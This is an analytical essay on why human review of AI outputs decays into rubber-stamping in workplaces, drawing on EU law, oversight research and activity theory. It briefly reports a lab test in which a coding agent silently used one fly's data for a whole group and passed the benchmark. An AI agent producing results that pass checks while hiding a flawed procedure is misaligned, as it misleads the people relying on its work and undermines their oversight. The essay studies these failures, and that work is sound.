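# Why human oversight of AI breaks down in workplace routines: activity theory and the evidence

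## What human reviewers of AI are asked to do and how review fails

Human oversight of AI means having a person watch what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. In most workplaces, this oversight is modest. A physician reads the visit note that software drafted from a recorded consultation, a lawyer checks a machine-written brief before it goes to court, and a moderator decides whether a post flagged by a classifier stays up. Each is a reviewer, someone whose job includes checking an AI output before or after it takes effect. Often the checking declines over time, even though the procedure still assigns a reviewer.

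Organizations have good reasons to want human reviewers. Testing before release misses errors that turn up only in use, and a system that worked well last year can get worse as patients, laws or slang change. Most people want a human to make some judgments, such as whether a refusal of benefits is fair. Someone also has to be accountable when harm occurs.

That last reason can be misused, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns against using the reviewer to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) also recalls an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983: an organization installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

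Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three levels of difficulty: taking over when the system fails, finding and correcting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Everyday review mostly aims at the middle level, catching errors.

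### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets out its main oversight duty in Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable those people to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, halt the system with a stop button or something similar, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can lift that rule for policing,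 migration, border control and asylum.

The organization that uses the system also has a duty. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, that Article 26(2) requires a hospital to give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They expect most clinical AI tools to count as high-risk.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Guides written before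 the amendment, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, still give August 2026 as the start date.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

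Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization that places a person between the output and the decision can argue that the article no longer applies. This tempts organizations to add a reviewer for show. On the usual reading, a token reviewer does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and if they routinely apply the machine's answer, the decision is still solely automated. Relying on a token review can therefore be unlawful.

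The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, but an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the 2016 wording stands for now.

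### Three ways review fails

Rubber-stamping means approving an output without doing the inspection that the approval is supposed to certify. Disregard means opening or receiving the output but giving it no weight in the decision. A workaround is an unofficial departure from the prescribed procedure that lets work continue. The examples below are invented but ordinary.

| | Clinic | Law office | Moderation queue |
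|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamping | A physician signs an AI-drafted visit note unread. | A partner signs a brief without opening the cases that the AI cited. | A moderator confirms a proposed removal without watching the video. |
| Disregard | A radiologist opens the AI's marked-up scan, then reports from the original image alone. | An associate opens the AI's list of risky clauses, then marks up the contract as if the list did not exist. | A moderator sees the AI's severity score and gives it no thought in any decision. |
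| Workaround | A nurse types the same stock reason into every alert because the software will not proceed without one. | A paralegal checks citations in a personal chatbot account because the approved tool is slow. | A moderator picks a nearly right category because the right one sends the post back to the queue. |

Disregarding an AI's output is sometimes reasonable. Article 14 protects the power to ignore an output in a particular situation, and a radiologist who has learned that a tool is poor may be right to look past it. Disregard becomes a problem when it becomes a habit, because the hospital then believes that the radiologist and the tool are both contributing to the reading of each scan when only the radiologist is.

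Workarounds are even harder to assess, because some of them protect the people affected by the decision. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centers used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. If an adviser in one of those offices had quietly re-entered a client's answers to get the client into a more suitable category, a count of rule-breaking would have recorded this breach of procedure as a failure, even though it may well have been the only human oversight that worked in that office.

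### Acceptance and detection

The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch and correct. It is more useful for identifying rubber-stamping than the acceptance rate, which is the share of AI outputs that reviewers let through unchanged. Most software can easily report the acceptance rate, but that rate does not show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping.

Suppose three reviewers each check the same hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain a serious error. Reviewer A corrects 45 of the errors and passes the other 955 drafts unchanged. Reviewer B passes all 1,000 unchanged. Reviewer C rewords 45 sound drafts and misses every error.

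| | Passed unchanged | Errors corrected | Acceptance rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 955 | 45 of 50 | 95.5% | 90% |
| Reviewer B | 1,000 | 0 of 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Reviewer C | 955 | 0 of 50 | 95.5% | 0% |

A very good reviewer and a useless one sit four and a half points apart on acceptance, and A and C are identical. The arithmetic is simple. Let *e* be the share of drafts with an error, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of sound drafts that the reviewer changes anyway. Then:

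acceptance rate = 1 − [*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*]

A manager who sees only the left-hand side cannot work out the three unknowns from that one number. If the AI improves so that only 1% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer as careful as A, who still catches 90% of those errors and changes nothing else, will accept 99.1% of drafts. Careful review of an accurate system therefore produces a high acceptance rate.

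Measuring detection requires knowing where the errors are, either by planting them or by having experts re-read a sample. A low detection rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because a conscientious reviewer who reads every line but lacks the knowledge to spot the mistake will also score badly. Rubber-stamping means approving work without inspecting it, so evidence for it has to include something about the inspection itself, such as whether the reviewer opened the source record or how long the draft was on the screen.

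### What a reviewer needs

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the reviewer understands what the system can do, where it tends to fail and what it is meant for.
- **Observation:** the reviewer can see and interpret enough of what the system is doing.
- **Control:** the reviewer can direct the system, for instance by limiting its access to data or requiring confirmation before certain steps.
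- **Timely intervention:** the reviewer can pause, correct, reverse or shut down the work before an error compounds.

The fourth, intervention, depends on the other three. A pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders had mostly provided ways to intervene, with some control, but had neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the system has done.

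Their conditions concern what the reviewer is able to do. The EDPS uses a slightly different list, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, which adds that the reviewer's intentions must fit the role. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare recipients' reported income from 2016 to 2019, shows why intentions matter. Staff were formally responsible for validating debt notices, but management set targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Many staff processed the notices without proper review, even though, by the EDPS's account, they had the power and the understanding to override the system.

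Reviewers who lack the time, training, authority or expertise to oversee AI can still be blamed when it fails. Passi and Singh borrow the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone better placed to absorb responsibility for a failure than to prevent it. Part of their remedy is that employers should provide all four whenever they assign oversight.

### Overseeing agents

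A reviewer of a note or a brief inspects the document, but a reviewer of an AI agent's work also has to inspect the procedure behind the result. An agent takes a goal in plain language, forms a plan and carries it out with tools such as browsers, code and databases. Whoever sets the goal delegates the choice of method as well as the work, and a result that looks correct can come from a bad procedure.

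Passi and Singh saw this happen in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory averages the speeds for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the figures fell within the permitted margin and the benchmark marked them correct. The team found the fault only when it went back through the steps. Its lead researcher described a subtler error of the same kind, which arises because two programming languages number video frames from different starting points. If an agent overlooks this, it attaches every label to the wrong frame, yet the code runs cleanly and the graph looks fine.

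Reading the full record is a poor solution because the record can be much longer than the answer being checked. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to name the two cities.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use agents at work. The developers limited what an agent could touch before it started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They found agent-written code hard to review and developed shortcuts, which led to what Dhanorkar and colleagues call "efficient, not perfect" oversight. One shortcut was to treat passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests can miss errors, however,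 and the fruit-fly analysis had also passed its test.

This evidence is early and thin. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and what people say in interviews may not match what they do. The laboratory team had good reason to look closely because it was evaluating agents, so its experience shows how hard checking is but is little evidence of whether people keep it up. The two works are not fully independent, since Passi is an author of both.

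### The reviewer or the workplace

A check can become a formality because the reviewer stops paying attention, which happens in well-run offices as well as bad ones. Article 14 reflects this concern by asking that overseers remain aware of automation bias. A 2025 legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address two other causes, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. The cases of the Polish advisers and the Robodebt staff fit this argument well. But the EDPS chose them to illustrate flawed assumptions about oversight, and they don't show how the same people would have done with more time and discretion.

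Activity theory, a tradition in psychology and the study of work, explains what people do through the tools, rules and division of labor around them, and through the conflicts built into those arrangements. When reviewers' checking drifts into routine approval, disregard and workarounds, evidence can show whether the workplace explains this more than the individual's attention does.

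## Activity theory and its account of contradictions at work

Activity theory began in Soviet psychology in the 1920s and 1930s. Its founders held that thinking goes on between people, their tools and the things they work on, as well as inside the head. Sannino and Engeström (2018), in *Cultural-historical activity theory*, illustrate this with a list from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who counted the scholar's desk, the judge's bench and the truck driver's seat among the mind's places. If this is right, explaining why a doctor signed a note without reading it requires studying the clinic as well as the doctor.

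### From one person's act to collective work

The first part of activity theory comes from Lev Vygotsky. Psychologists commonly described behavior as a stimulus followed by a response. In a sketch from 1930, Vygotsky added a tool or sign between the two, which people bring in to change how they respond. In one of his examples, a person who ought to get out of bed but would rather sleep counts to three and gets up on "three". Vygotsky distinguished tools, which act on things, from signs, such as language, diagrams and number systems, which direct people's behavior. A checklist taped to a monitor is a sign in this sense, and so is a drafted visit note, because it steers what the doctor recalls of the visit.

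Aleksei Leont'ev, Vygotsky's pupil and collaborator, also disliked the two-part scheme of stimulus and response. In *The Problem of Activity and Psychology* (Leont'ev, 1978), he found it underlying schools of psychology that otherwise had little in common. But Vygotsky's alternative still described one person using one tool, and most work involves other people.

Leont'ev answered with a story about a primeval hunt, which Engeström (1987) quotes at length in *Learning by Expanding*. Some members of a band, the beaters, frighten a herd toward others who lie in ambush. A beater wants food but drives it away. Viewed alone, this behavior is "senseless and unjustified". It makes sense only because other people will kill the animals and share the meat. Leont'ev called the frightening of the game an *action* and the whole hunt an *activity*. The division of labor separates the beater's immediate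 goal (scaring the herd) from the motive for taking part (hunger).

A reviewer is in much the same position as the beater. Checking a drafted note does not directly help a patient, but it matters because another clinician will later rely on the note. If the reviewer sees no sign that anyone does, checking becomes like beating the bushes with no hunters waiting. Leont'ev thought that where labor is divided, most people take part in activities without being fully aware of what those activities are for.

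### How an action becomes an operation

Leont'ev separated three levels of what people do. An activity is directed at an object, which Leont'ev called its motive. People carry out an activity through actions, each with a conscious goal. They carry out actions through operations, practiced steps that depend on the conditions at hand and that people seldom notice.

Learning to drive shows how one level turns into another. For a learner, changing gear is an action with its own goal, and it takes the learner's full attention. With practice it becomes an operation within a larger action, such as climbing a hill, and the driver stops thinking about it. If the lever sticks, the driver looks down, and changing gear becomes an action again. Operations are also the part of work that people most easily hand over to machines, as they did with the automatic gearbox. *Learning by Expanding* describes tools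 as "crystallized operations".

This is usually a good thing, because nobody could drive or read an X-ray while attending to every step. But an operation suits the conditions under which the person learned it, and a reviewer is there for the occasions when conditions differ. A reviewer who has practiced on hundreds of sound drafts develops a routine for handling sound drafts.

Engeström applied the same thinking to a case where skill broke down. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had reported that RAF pilots in a Cambridge flight simulator showed no decline when they did one part of the task for a long time, but got worse when they had to do all the parts together. They often did not notice this, and blamed the experimenter or the apparatus. Bartlett explained the decline by a loosening of the pilot's central control. Engeström objected that flying depends on a division of labor, especially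 between pilot and ground control, even though it looks like a lonely job, and that researchers might look for the explanation there. But he offered no data for this, and the decline happened inside a simulator, where performance can worsen for reasons that have little to do with an organization.

### The activity system

Leont'ev never turned the hunt into a general model. Engeström did so in 1987, drawing a triangle of six connected parts now known as the activity system:

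- **Subject:** the person or group whose point of view the analyst adopts.
- **Object:** the raw material or problem that the activity works on and turns into an outcome.
- **Tools:** the physical instruments and the signs that people use on the object.
- **Rules:** the regulations, norms and conventions, written or unwritten, that limit what people do.
- **Community:** everyone who shares the same general object.
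- **Division of labor:** who does which task, and who has power and status over whom.

The object is the hardest of these to define. It outlasts any single goal and gives people a reason to set goals. In medicine, the general object is health and illness, while the specific object on a given morning is one patient's complaint. Sannino and Engeström note that medical practitioners agree on the general object but, when pressed, describe it differently depending on their history and their place in the division of labor. A doctor, a billing clerk and a compliance officer at the same hospital can therefore handle the same note while, in a sense, working on different objects.

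The choice of subject also affects how an analyst interprets an action. A doctor's shortcut will look like a breach if the analyst chooses the compliance officer as the subject, but may look like the only way to finish the day if the subject is the doctor. Partly for this reason, later activity theorists take at least two activity systems with a partly shared object as their smallest unit of study.

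### Four levels of contradiction

In activity theory, a contradiction is a lasting structural conflict within an activity system or between systems. The idea comes from Hegel and Marx by way of the Soviet philosopher Evald Il'enkov. *Learning by Expanding* sorts contradictions into four levels and illustrates them with the work of a general practitioner.

*Primary* contradictions lie within each part of the system. Marx argued that anything people make for sale has both a use value, which is what it does for its user, and an exchange value, which is what it is worth in trade. These two values can conflict. A general practitioner's drugs, for example, are both remedies and products that companies advertise and sell for profit. In Leont'ev's harsher example, a doctor who buys a small-town practice may sincerely want to relieve suffering, yet has to hope for enough sick people to make a living.

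*Secondary* contradictions arise between parts of an activity system. The practitioner's diagnostic categories are tools that suit well-defined diseases, but more and more patients have interrelated physical, psychological and social complaints. Engeström's other example is a rigid hierarchy that keeps people from doing what a new tool makes possible.

*Tertiary* contradictions arise between an older form of the activity and a newer one. For example, if administrators order doctors to practice more holistic medicine, the doctors may formally adopt the new procedures but keep working in the old way, which would look a lot like rubber-stamping from the outside.

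*Quaternary* contradictions arise between the activity and its neighboring activities. Engeström lists four main kinds, which use the activity's results, supply its tools, train its people or write its rules. When the doctor advises a patient to live differently and the patient resists, medical work conflicts with the demands of the patient's own life.

A project at the University of Helsinki's City Center library shows how one level of contradiction can lead to another. According to Sannino and Engeström, the librarians had long faced a primary contradiction because they had to give researchers useful services, mostly free of charge, and also prove that they were worth the money. Then Google and similar services let researchers find literature from their desks. Visits fell, and the librarians' old object, a researcher who needs books and articles, seemed to be disappearing while their tools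 and rules stayed the same. The librarians redesigned their services around research groups and met resistance from some colleagues and clients. Shortly afterwards, the university reorganized its library system, and the new local model had to fit into the new system.

### Contradictions, disturbances and ordinary problems

Researchers cannot observe a contradiction directly. Sannino and Engeström say that researchers have to approach it through its manifestations, and they object to treating the word as a synonym for tension, conflict or dilemma. Researchers can observe a disturbance, which is a visible hitch or departure from the expected flow of work.

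*Using Activity Theory to transform medical work and learning* (Engeström and Pyörälä, 2020) describes a Helsinki patient with several chronic conditions who told a researcher that her doctors learned about one another's decisions only if she passed the information on. In a recent acute episode she had been unable to explain her situation. Engeström and Pyörälä trace this disturbance to the way the city had organized care, in which each doctor answered alone for one part of the patient, specialists and general practitioners used separate instruments, and market rules pushed clinics toward short-term savings. If the same failure had happened because a computer was down that day, it would have been an ordinary problem that a technician could fix. A rough test for telling the two kinds of trouble apart is whether the trouble comes back after someone fixes it.

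The theory is most open to challenge when analysts infer a hidden conflict from a visible problem, because an analyst who expects contradictions can find one behind almost any difficulty. To guard against this, Sannino and Engeström require the analyst to trace how a contradiction developed over time. This takes far more work than filling in the theory's triangle diagram, and a lot of applied research skips it. *Contradictions of High-Technology Capitalism and the Emergence of New Forms of Work* (2012) repeats Engeström's warning that without its historical analysis of capitalism, the theory could become "another management toolkit".

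Activity theorists also see contradictions as the source of change. They think people can resolve one only by working out a new form of the activity, not by balancing priorities better. *Learning by Expanding* quotes Il'enkov's view that every improvement in work first appears as a departure from the accepted norm by one or a few people, and becomes the norm if others adopt it. By that reasoning, a workaround could be a lapse or the first version of a better procedure, so someone has to find out which it is before banning it.

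Soviet researchers made little use of this part of the theory. Engeström (1999), in an introduction to the German edition of *Learning by Expanding*, recalls that they mostly studied children's play and learning, and that contradictions remained "an extremely touchy issue". From the 1970s on, Western researchers applied the theory to workplaces. In the Helsinki group's method, practitioners watch recordings of disturbances in their own work and help analyze them. This practice later became part of a workplace intervention called the Change Laboratory.

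### The office cleaners

One of the Helsinki group's early studies, published by Engeström in 1986, examined cleaners at a large commercial cleaning company. The cleaners worked to measured schedules and written instructions, and the researchers filmed some of them in standard office rooms. When asked to vacuum, many dragged the machine to the far end of the room and worked clumsily backward to the door. When asked to mop, they moved the mop as if washing the floor, although the job was to push loose dirt into a pile.

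Some of the cleaners laughed with embarrassment when they saw the film. Several said they had learned to clean this way at home. One, who always started in the farthest corner "so that I don't leave my own footprints there", admitted that vacuuming leaves no footprints.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the history of housework. In the first decades of the twentieth century, intensive propaganda urged Finns to clean thoroughly every week, with plenty of water, to fight tuberculosis and parasites. Housing and medicine improved, but the habit stayed, and people came to pursue spotlessness for its own sake. Commercial cleaning had a different object, a measured area that had to reach an agreed "appropriate level of cleanness". Many cleaners experienced their paid work as a degraded version of what they did at home, which the researchers called "the cleaner's bad conscience". It led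 cleaners to do more than the instructions required, often causing them stress and time pressure.

The researchers invited the cleaners to examine the conflicts in the company's way of working. A supervisor could easily have blamed all this on poor training and ordered a refresher course, but the researchers thought that would only have taught the cleaners to put up with the system.

Sannino and Engeström, who retell the study, say "many" and "several" without giving counts. The cleaners' own remarks support the link to cleaning at home, but the longer chain from tuberculosis campaigns to the way they mop is the researchers' interpretation. Still, the study is useful for anyone who thinks of oversight problems only as people doing too little, because these workers did too much, for a reason the schedule did not account for.

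### A drafted visit note, as an illustration

The following case is invented. It illustrates how the theory works and is not evidence that doctors behave this way.

A general practitioner uses an ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the visit note from it. The clinic requires doctors to check every line before they sign. With the doctor as the subject, the activity system looks like this:

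| Part | In this clinic |
|---|---|
| Subject | The doctor |
| Object | The patient's illness |
| Tools | The scribe and its draft, the record software, the doctor's medical knowledge |
| Rules | Check every line before signing; 20-minute appointments; what a note must contain for billing |
| Community | The patient, nurses, other clinicians who will read the note, billing staff, managers |
| Division of labor | The doctor checks the scribe's draft and answers for mistakes; a manager decides how many patients the doctor sees |

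Before using the scribe, the doctor saw 20 patients a day and spent five minutes writing each note, or 100 minutes in all. Checking a draft properly takes three minutes, or 60 minutes a day for 20 patients, so the doctor could keep the rule and still save 40 minutes. But the manager has heard that checking a draft takes about a minute, which would save 80 minutes, and books four more appointments to fill them. The doctor now has 20 minutes to check 24 notes, or 50 seconds each, when checking them properly would take 72 minutes.

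The scribe works and the rule is sensible, but they conflict because the clinic bought the scribe to save time and following the rule takes time. This is a secondary contradiction, meaning one between two parts of the system. The manager's power over the schedule makes it worse, and doctors stop reading even though nobody in the clinic decided that they should.

In the first week the doctor compares each line with a fresh memory of the visit, finds a wrong dose and corrects it. At this stage checking is an action with its own goal, finding errors. Most drafts turn out to be fine. After some weeks the doctor's goal is to close the visit and call in the next patient, and checking has become an operation in which the doctor scrolls down, glances at the medication list and signs. An experienced driver still changes gear when doing it without thinking, but a doctor who scrolls without thinking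 goes through the movements of checking and no longer looks for errors. An unfamiliar drug name might turn checking back into an action, but the doctor would probably miss a plausible mistake.

There is also a primary contradiction between the note's use value for the next clinician and its exchange value for the clinic, which uses it to bill. A note that looks complete supports the bill whether or not anyone has read it. A second conflict between parts is between the tool and the object, because a scribe works from sound and much of a physical examination is silent. The trade magazine Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors have to say their findings aloud for the scribe to include them. It also reports that scribes write longer notes than clinicians do, so a rule about checking every line takes more time to follow.

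The tertiary contradiction is between writing notes and editing them. Medical Economics describes physicians as moving from writing clinical documentation to editing it, while they remain responsible for what it says. A doctor who has always worked out a diagnosis by writing up the visit may find that habit hard to give up, and could rewrite sentences that are already sound, much as the cleaners mopped floors that were already clean enough. So the same clinic might have one doctor who barely reads the drafts and another who rewrites them unnecessarily.

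At the quaternary level, the clinic's neighbors include the vendor that supplies the scribe, the medical school that taught the doctor to write notes, the authority that sets documentation rules, and the patient, who takes the plan home. Each can disrupt the clinic's routine. For instance, if the vendor updates the software, the drafts may contain new kinds of error that the doctor may miss, because the habit of glancing at the medication list was suited to the old ones.

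An observer in the clinic would see disturbances: unsigned notes piling up at six in the evening, a pharmacist calling about a dose, a record of an examination that never took place. A dead microphone would be an ordinary problem. Some doctors might opt out of using an AI scribe altogether. About 30% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, have declined to use AI scribes, according to Medical Economics, and some physicians stopped using one after they caught errors and decided they could not trust it.

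Any invented case, including this one, can be made coherent. A doctor with ten patients a day might start to skim the drafts in the same way, simply because they are nearly always right.

### Studies that apply the theory to AI at work

Researchers have begun to use activity theory to study AI in real jobs. The study closest to the reviewing doctor's case is *From Tools to Agents*, for which Afshari-Mofrad and Abedini (2025) interviewed practicing physicians about AI in telehealth (medical care at a distance). They sorted the responses into three of Engeström's four levels of contradiction. At the primary level, physicians saw AI both as a way to work more efficiently and as a distraction or a threat to their skills. At the secondary level, the conflict was over the division of labor, especially who is responsible for a decision that AI helped to make. At the tertiary level, AI-supported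 care clashed with a tradition that puts the clinician's judgment at the center of treatment.

The physicians were open to AI that analyzes a patient's history or predicts future illness, but they resisted AI that prescribes treatment, citing autonomy, liability and the emotional side of care. Some of this resistance may concern employers more than software, since Afshari-Mofrad and Abedini find that AI on commercial platforms may also come across as managerial control. They recommend making accountability clearer and giving physicians a say in the design.

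These physicians' opinions about AI are good evidence that accountability worries doctors. But like the interviews with software developers who use agents, they are poor evidence of how people check outputs when they are busy. If checking has become an operation in Leont'ev's sense, it is also something people are bad at reporting.

*Servants and masters* (Allen, White and colleagues, 2022) is less directly about oversight. The researchers interviewed 11 procurement staff at the oil company BP, which had begun to try out AI and commissioned the research. They based their questions on the parts of the activity system. Most of the staff thought of AI as something in the future, and some gave Siri and Alexa as examples. Their biggest worry about rules was who would own the intellectual property that an AI system produced. All of them expected AI to affect other people's jobs, but not their own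 very much. One interviewee touched on oversight, saying that it does not matter whether a person or an AI drafts a contract as long as the party ultimately responsible is not a machine.

Allen and colleagues redraw Engeström's triangle with a future AI of human-like intelligence as the subject and the employee as the tool. This fits a reviewer whose only function is to supply a signature. But it rests on speculation that machines will have motives of their own, and guesses about the future from 11 buyers are not enough to support it. A schedule like the one in the invented clinic can explain how a reviewer becomes a formality, even if the machine has no motives.

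Other recent studies apply activity theory to different questions. *Why Interdisciplinary Teams Fail* (2024) examines how clinical and technical experts work together to build clinical AI. Martinez Marroquin and Senadji (2025), in *Activity theory as framework for analysis of workplace learning*, model learning on the job and use the model to assess chatbots based on generative AI. They identify contradictions that arise when technology made for formal education moves into the workplace. *The Impact of Generative AI Coding Assistants on Developers* (2025) examines how visually impaired programmers use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. It distinguishes contradictions, which run through the whole activity, from "misalignments", which are local mismatches that a designer can fix one at a time. Studies of review could use the same distinction. An awkwardly placed confirmation button would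 be a misalignment, while a quota that leaves reviewers no time to read what they are confirming would be a contradiction that moving the button would not fix.

None of this work involved following reviewers through their ordinary working days to see how they check AI outputs. Activity theory's own research tradition sets a higher standard. The Helsinki researchers filmed the cleaners before asking them for explanations, and the most revealing remarks came from people watching themselves do something they had not known they did.

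Researchers outside activity theory have studied AI-drafted notes more directly. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, researchers asked 30 clinicians why they change the drafts, building on an earlier comparison of paired versions of notes. They recruited 25 of the 30 solely from a pool of heavy users, so people who had given up on the tool had little chance of being included. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (2026), an evaluation in England, combined interviews with 45 people and 16 hours of observation in two primary care and two hospital settings. The evaluators planned to observe work before and after the scribe was introduced, but they could not do the second round at one of the four sites because staff there were not regularly using the scribe.

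## What activity theory predicts about reviewers, and the rival explanations

The main objection to activity theory is that it can explain any outcome after the fact, so it gives a manager no reason to expect one outcome over another. In the invented clinic, a conflict between saving time and checking every line explained why doctors stopped reading the drafts. If they had kept reading, an analyst could have said that a conflict between the scribe's errors and the doctors' duty to patients kept them alert.

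### Whether activity theory explains or only describes

In *On the Evolution of Activity Theory*, the philosopher David Bakhurst (2006) traces the problem to a change in the theory's purpose. He writes that the Russian founders used the concept of activity to answer the philosophical question of how a mind can relate to a world at all, but that in the West activity theory has become less a theory than a method for studying activity systems. Bakhurst believes that Il'enkov, who saw activity as constant change, would be dismayed by much of what is now called activity theory. If Bakhurst is right, the triangle cannot be false, because it is a list of things to look at.

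How researchers use activity theory supports Bakhurst's view. In *Making HCI theory work*, Clemmensen, Nardi and Kaptelinin sorted 109 papers on human-computer interaction by how they used the theory. They found five uses, one of which was to guide and support empirical analysis. Used as a guide, the theory helps researchers decide what to record but does not commit them to a result.

Activity theory can be loose even as a guide. The object is supposed to set the limits of an activity system, and an analyst who has not fixed the object can keep adding neighboring activities until a conflict turns up. In *Losing by Expanding*, Spinuzzi (2011) checked whether the object set those limits in seven case studies of professional communication. Only one study clearly used the object to define the activity. Two named no object, two worked the object out from an activity already chosen, and in the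 other two the relationship was unclear. The sample is small and comes from one field, and Spinuzzi considers the studies good.

Specialists also disagree about what goes where in the triangle. In a 2010 discussion on an activity theory mailing list, *Where and What Is A Boundary?*, the education researcher David Kellogg asked why teachers' guidelines and targets should count as "tools" rather than "rules" or "division of labor". Another participant, Denise Newnham, complained that people used the triangle as a "Christmas tree" to hang findings on. A clinic's instruction to check every line could go in any of Kellogg's three categories, and the choice would change which parts of the system seem to be in conflict.

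Leading activity theorists share some of these worries. Yrjö Engeström, who wrote *Learning by Expanding*, and Annalisa Sannino complained in 2011 that "contradiction" had become a "fashionable catchword with little theoretical content and analytical power" (quoted in *Contradictions and Technology in Higher Education*, 2014).

They also offered a stricter procedure. Engeström and Sannino (2011), in *Discursive manifestations of contradictions in organizational change efforts*, analyzed the full transcripts of eight Change Laboratory sessions, which ran to 189,398 words. Using particular turns of phrase as a first clue, they looked for four kinds of talk:

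- **Dilemmas**, in which people express incompatible evaluations.
- **Conflicts**, in which they disagree or oppose one another.
- **Critical conflicts**, in which inner doubts paralyze someone.
- **Double binds**, in which every available alternative is unacceptable.

The last two were the most useful for identifying contradictions in the system. This is an improvement because a second researcher can read the same transcript and disagree. But the approach still identifies contradictions from what people say about trouble they already have, so it does not show that the theory could have predicted that trouble.

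Engeström's reply to another critic is weaker. The psychologist Aaro Toomela had called activity theory a dead end in 2000 and again in 2008. In *The Future of Activity Theory*, Engeström (2008) answered that citations of the theory had grown steeply and that Toomela had cited none of its recent concrete studies. The point about the missing studies is fair, but the growth in citations does not help his case, since a scheme that fits every workplace could easily become popular for that reason.

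### Conflict over labor

Marxist critics object instead that Engeström kept Marx's vocabulary but dropped the conflict between workers and employers. Avis (2007), in *Engeström’s version of activity theory*, argues that the approach has radical potential but sidelines social antagonism, so it can easily become a conservative, technical practice. Avis (2009), in *Transformation or transformism*, adds that it neglects power and the wider society around the workplace.

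In *From ‘activity’ to ‘labour’*, Warmington thinks that workplace researchers fail to distinguish two kinds of contradiction. One is a poor fit between parts of a local practice, such as a form that doesn't suit the cases. The other comes with paid employment, in which an employer buys labor-power, a person's capacity to work, and gains by getting more out of it. Workers respond by asking for more pay or with "evasive performativity strategies", which could well include signing drafts unread. Warmington also objects that Engeström conflates the division of labor by task, as between a doctor and a nurse, with the division by power, as between a doctor and a manager.

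Warmington managed a project from 2004 to 2008 that applied Engeström's methods to children's services in five English local authorities. One authority, which the researchers call Seaside, repeatedly reorganized its staff into teams that mixed professions, and some staff came under managers from outside their profession. Much of what the team studied by the project learned early on was which colleagues knew what. Warmington argues that the reorganizations also served to make the workforce more flexible, which a study of local learning could easily miss.

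Engeström finds a "primary contradiction" between use value and exchange value in every activity under capitalism. In *Where is the primary contradiction?*, Rocha (2020) describes looking for it in a British public organization and struggling to identify it. Rocha concludes that Engeström's theory has picked the wrong conflict, and that Marx was mainly concerned with how employers extract a surplus from workers. A simpler problem is that a conflict present in every workplace cannot explain why reviewers check carefully in one and not in another. Predictions have to come from conflicts that vary, such as the one between a checking rule and a schedule.

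Engeström concedes that hierarchy is hard to show within a single activity system. The 2008 lecture proposes treating management as a separate system that sends rules to the people doing the work, and including the client's activity as well. *Power relations in organizational change* (2018) takes a similar direction, combining the theory with research on forms of power to give a "less managerialist" account of change. Separating management from the work suits the study of reviewers, because a manager may be focused on getting a complete audit record while the reviewer is focused on a patient's illness.

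If the trouble in the clinic is a local misfit, a better schedule should end it. If Avis and Warmington are right, managers will always have a reason to fill any time saved with more cases, and a better schedule will gradually stop helping unless someone has the power to defend it.

### Three predictions fixed in advance

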